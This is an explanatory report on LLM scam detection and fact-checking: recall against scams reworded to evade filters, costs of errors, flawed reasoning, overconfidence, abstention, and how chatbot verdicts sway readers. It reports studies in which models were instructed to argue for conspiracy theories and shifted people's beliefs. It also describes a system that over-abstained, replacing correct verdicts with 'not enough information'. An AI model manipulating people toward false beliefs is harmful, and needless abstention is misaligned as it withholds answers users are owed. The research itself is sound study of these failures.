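Scammers can change their messages when a filter starts to catch them, but the messages in a test are fixed. In an early test, *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models detected ordinary scam messages and 126 that GPT-4 had reworded to look less suspicious. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall fell from 82% to 67%, Claude 3 Haiku's from 85% to 72% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 85% to 70%. Some of the reworded messages may also contain less evidence of fraud, in which case a person would miss more of them too.

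The same group trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 messages, a third of them reworded scams, and combined it with four simpler classifiers. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system was 90% accurate on the reworded set, compared with 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The 2024 paper reports 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in what appears to be the same test.) The training and test messages came from some of the same public sources, and a similar method produced the reworded scams in both, so the system might do worse against scammers who reword differently. The group tested no newer commercial models, so these results don't show how well current ones would perform.

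### What each mistake costs

Accuracy counts a missed scam and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are.

A mail filter needs a very low false-positive rate, even if it misses more phishing. It handles every message, and nobody may notice when it hides a real invoice or job offer, whereas phishing that gets through still has to fool the reader.

When a bank holds a suspicious payment, it can phone the customer to check, so a false alarm delays the payment and takes some staff time. A missed scam can cost the customer their savings, or cost the bank money if it has to refund them. A bank can therefore accept many false alarms for each scam it stops, as long as its staff can check them all.

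A false alarm from a chatbot may only lead someone to call the real company, though it could also lead them to turn down a real job. False reassurance can be worse than no answer, because the person already had doubts and the chatbot removed them.

If each kind of mistake has a price, the total cost is:

cost = missed scams × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Take GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with their average scores from Litvak's six general prompts, 1,000 emails, and an invented cost of £1 for each false alarm. These are the totals, to the nearest £10:

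| Phishing emails in 1,000 | Cost of a miss | No detector | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £50 | £500 | £300 | £540 |
| 10 | £500 | £5,000 | £2,030 | £780 |
| 500 | £50 | £25,000 | £9,680 | £1,580 |

In the first row, Gemini 3 Flash is the better choice, and GPT-5.2 costs more than having no detector. GPT-5.2 misses almost no phishing emails, but it blocks about 512 legitimate emails to stop nine or ten phishing ones. The ranking reverses if a miss costs ten times as much. It also reverses if the costs stay the same but half of the emails are phishing, as in the benchmark. When 1% of emails are phishing, GPT-5.2 costs less than Gemini 3 Flash only if a miss costs more than about 121 times as much as a false alarm.

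Litvak's own combined score reflects a judgement about how much false positives matter. It falls steeply once the false-positive rate passes 10%, so GPT-5.2 with one of the general prompts scores only 1.2 out of 100, with a recall of 81.5% and a false-positive rate of 22.2%. That penalty is reasonable for a mail filter, but a bank with enough staff to follow up by phone might still find the model useful.

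## Does a correct verdict help the person who asked?

A correct verdict usually helps. In a 2026 experiment, Americans trusted true headlines more and false ones less after a chatbot judged them correctly. Wrong verdicts had the opposite effect, sometimes just as large. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the model gave sound reasons or warned people when it might be wrong.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

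Suppose someone asks a model whether Marlow Bay halved its library budget in 2025, when the accounts show a fall from £4.0 million to £3.1 million. The model answers "Refuted: the budget rose to £4.3 million." The verdict is right, but the model invented the reason. The scoring program discards the reason and marks the answer correct, yet the person who asked now has a figure about as wrong as the £2.0 million the claim implied.

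*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) scored models' reasons separately from their verdicts. It used 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study it cited. Reviewers at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models read the claim and the full study, then gave a verdict and an explanation.

When the verdict was right, GPT-5 split the explanation into separate objections, each consisting of one fault in the claim's reasoning, such as hasty generalisation, and the facts behind it. An objection matched the reviewer's if the fault was the same and the content was much the same. Ghafoor and colleagues then checked whether the study supported the unmatched objections, and whether these were relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

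| Model | Right verdict, no evidence | Right verdict, with the study | Reasoning matched the reviewer's | Objections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 85% | 75% | 32% of claims | 18% |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 82% | 73% | 15% of claims | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 77% | 45% | 8% of claims | 13% |

GPT-5 reached the right verdict about 75% of the time but matched the reviewer's reasoning on only 32% of the claims. That 43-point gap overstates how often its reasoning was faulty, because a different reason can be just as good. For example, the reviewer's only objection to a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine was that it made a hasty generalisation. A model objected that the claim left out relevant findings, and this objection passed the checks. The last column is a better guide to faulty reasoning. By that measure, between one in eight and one in five objections were faulty.

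Even those figures are uncertain, partly because the three tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency. One of the researchers, who knew which model had written each objection, rechecked by hand the objections that seemed to lack support in the study. This raised the share of Qwen3's objections that were unmatched but supported by the study from 50% to 81%.

More oddly, the first two columns show that all three models did better without the study, even though they could not then check how the claim misrepresented it. They may have memorized Health Feedback's reviews, or they may tend to reject surprising health claims. Every claim in the set is false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

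A model can also reason soundly and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model's answer to the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right evidence and correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts against the cited evidence detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Only someone who read the explanation would have learned the truth.

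### Does the model know when it may be wrong?

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. If a model gives every verdict 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, its error is 20 percentage points.

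The Brier score instead measures the error on each claim:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives that the claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Two invented models judge the same three claims:

| Claim | y | Model A's p | Squared error | Model B's p | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
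| False | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| False | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | | 0.14 |

Both models get two of the three verdicts right, but model A is much more confident in its mistake. Its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence to each verdict and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24.

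Models are often far too confident on hard claims. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims without searching and to state their confidence. The expected calibration error was 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) on SciFact and 39.4 points for GPT-4o-mini (2024) on HoVER, a set of claims that require combining several facts.

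Wang and colleagues reduced these errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points by estimating confidence differently. They measured the gap between the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as its next word. They also had the model explain the claim twice, once assuming it was true and once assuming it was false, and lowered the estimate if the explanations contradicted each other. A person using a chatbot doesn't see either signal.

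Wrong gold labels account for some of the apparent overconfidence. If 6.7% of labels are wrong, as in Seo and colleagues' audit, a perfect model that is always 100% confident will appear to be 6.7 points too confident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that correcting faulty reference answers and overly strict matching raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for a Claude Sonnet model. The corrections also made both models look noticeably better calibrated. Calibration errors of 20 or 40 points are probably too large to explain this way.

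Overconfidence also occurs outside fact-checking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average across a range of tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 professionally checked claims in 47 languages and found that the smaller models were less accurate but more confident. People who rely on small, cheap models may therefore get less reliable answers, stated more confidently.

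### When is it better not to answer?

A model that recognises its weak spots can decline to give a verdict, which researchers call abstention. Two numbers then describe its performance:

coverage = claims answered / all claims

selective accuracy = correct verdicts / claims answered

Abstention is useful if the model declines mainly the claims it would have got wrong. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested this with GPT-5.4 (2026) on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions. One version had no tools and one could search the web, and both had to answer every claim. A third could also search academic papers and run code, and it was allowed to answer "uncertain". The counts here follow from Yang's percentages:

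| GPT-5.4 | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 95 | 92 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Web search | 95 | 93 | 2 | 97.9% |
| More tools, may abstain | 89 | 87 | 2 | 97.8% |

Abstaining did not help in this test. The third version gave as many wrong verdicts as the search version and six fewer right ones, although Yang presents its 97.8% accuracy at 93.7% coverage as a useful trade-off. The claims may have been too easy to show a benefit, since a model that makes only two or three mistakes has few to avoid by declining. The expected calibration error with web search was only about 1 point, much better than in Wang and colleagues' results, but a model that is nearly always right can be well calibrated just by being nearly certain every time.

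Too much caution also makes a system less useful. Pavlíček and colleagues' program overrides a "supported" or "refuted" verdict unless it meets several conditions, one of which is that the model has also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way with enough confidence. In a version of the test where almost any search found the evidence, the system answered "not enough information" (NEI) to 34 claims that had a definite answer. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself had abstained on 15, and the program had overridden a definite verdict on the other 18. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

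A confident "not enough information" (NEI) verdict may deserve less trust than a confident "supported" or "refuted". In *Veri-R1* (2025), small Qwen and Llama models were more accurate on supported and refuted claims when they were more confident, but this did not hold consistently for NEI claims.

### What readers believe afterwards

An early experiment found that a chatbot's fact-checks did not help readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024). Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each one or could choose to see it, and others saw fact-checks written by people. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

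ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52% by counting "unsure" as wrong.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. Showing everyone ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Belief clearly shifted when ChatGPT was wrong or unsure, falling by about 13 points for true headlines it called false and rising by about 9 for false headlines it was unsure about. The rise is based on only two headlines, but it has a plausible explanation. ChatGPT's unsure replies often began with a statement that the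 story was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice when an explanation is wrong. Eighty online workers judged deliberately misleading claims that other people had written about facts in Wikipedia. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claim with an explanation that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written from those passages. The explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

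| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the explanation was right | When the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The first two rows cover the same claims, although the people in those rows did not see the explanations. Overall, explanations were as useful as passages and took about one minute per claim to read instead of two and a half. But people who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing. Many said it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. With these figures, explanations beat passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models often exceed that, but people may also check them less carefully if they expect them to be right.

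A fluent explanation is also weak evidence that a claim is true or false, because a model can write one for either side. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo argue for and against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it counted proposed missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13". Showing people both arguments made them less likely to follow a wrong one, but it did not make them more accurate overall than showing them the passages did.

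### Do people still follow newer models when they are wrong?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still tend to follow the ones they make. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss recent political headlines with GPT-5.1 (2025), which could search the web. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The chatbot came in a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each with its own news sources. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. These are the average changes in trust:

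| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false hurt about as much as a correct verdict helped. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect. An inconclusive answer made people trust false headlines less, unlike in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, but its effect on true headlines differed between the two studies. The chatbot's political slant made little difference.

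On balance the conversations helped, because most verdicts were right. Renault and colleagues likewise found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. But He and colleagues had told the chatbot to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites. Verdict leakage therefore probably raised the chatbot's accuracy, and a chatbot might help less with a new rumour.

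People resist wrong advice better when the evidence is easy to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5 14B (2024). Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research, with two evidence documents one click away. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. It made no significant difference whether the model explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation.

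Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links in a chatbot's answer, so ordinary users may catch fewer mistakes. Participants could also opt to do more research, which made it easier to reject a verdict than in Si and colleagues' test, where people had to choose between true and false.

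A model can also mislead people when instructed to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had several leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy came away trusting AI more than those whose chatbot argued against it. A later correction reversed the change in belief.

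Correcting people's false beliefs does not necessarily teach them to spot other false claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell true news from false.

### Advice on suspected scams

There is less evidence about scams. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, showed 78 people eight conversations, four of them scams. One group saw only the conversations, while the other also saw a score for how likely each was to be a scam and a prediction of what a scammer would say next. People with this extra information were 95.2% accurate and missed 3% of the scams, compared with 89.6% and 12% for people without it.

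More than half of the improvement came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised without help. Help raised that by 23 to 31 points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. People already recognised the other three scams at least 94% of the time, so help could add little. People with help also judged slightly more of the legitimate conversations correctly (93.5% versus 91.0%). Participants under 25 were worse than those aged 25 to 44 at spotting the fake job offer, and less likely to find the help useful.

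The researchers set the scores by hand, knowing the answers, and adapted the predictions from the real next messages, so no model produced this advice during the experiment. The result shows what perfect advice could achieve. Anyone who followed the scores would have been right every time, so the wrong answers show that some people ignored them. The experiment did not test what happens when a detector calls a scam safe.

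*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes feedback on how people respond to a detector's mistakes, but describes it as exploratory rather than a controlled evaluation. The fact-checking experiments suggest that many people would believe a wrong "safe" verdict, but someone about to send money might check more carefully than someone rating a headline.
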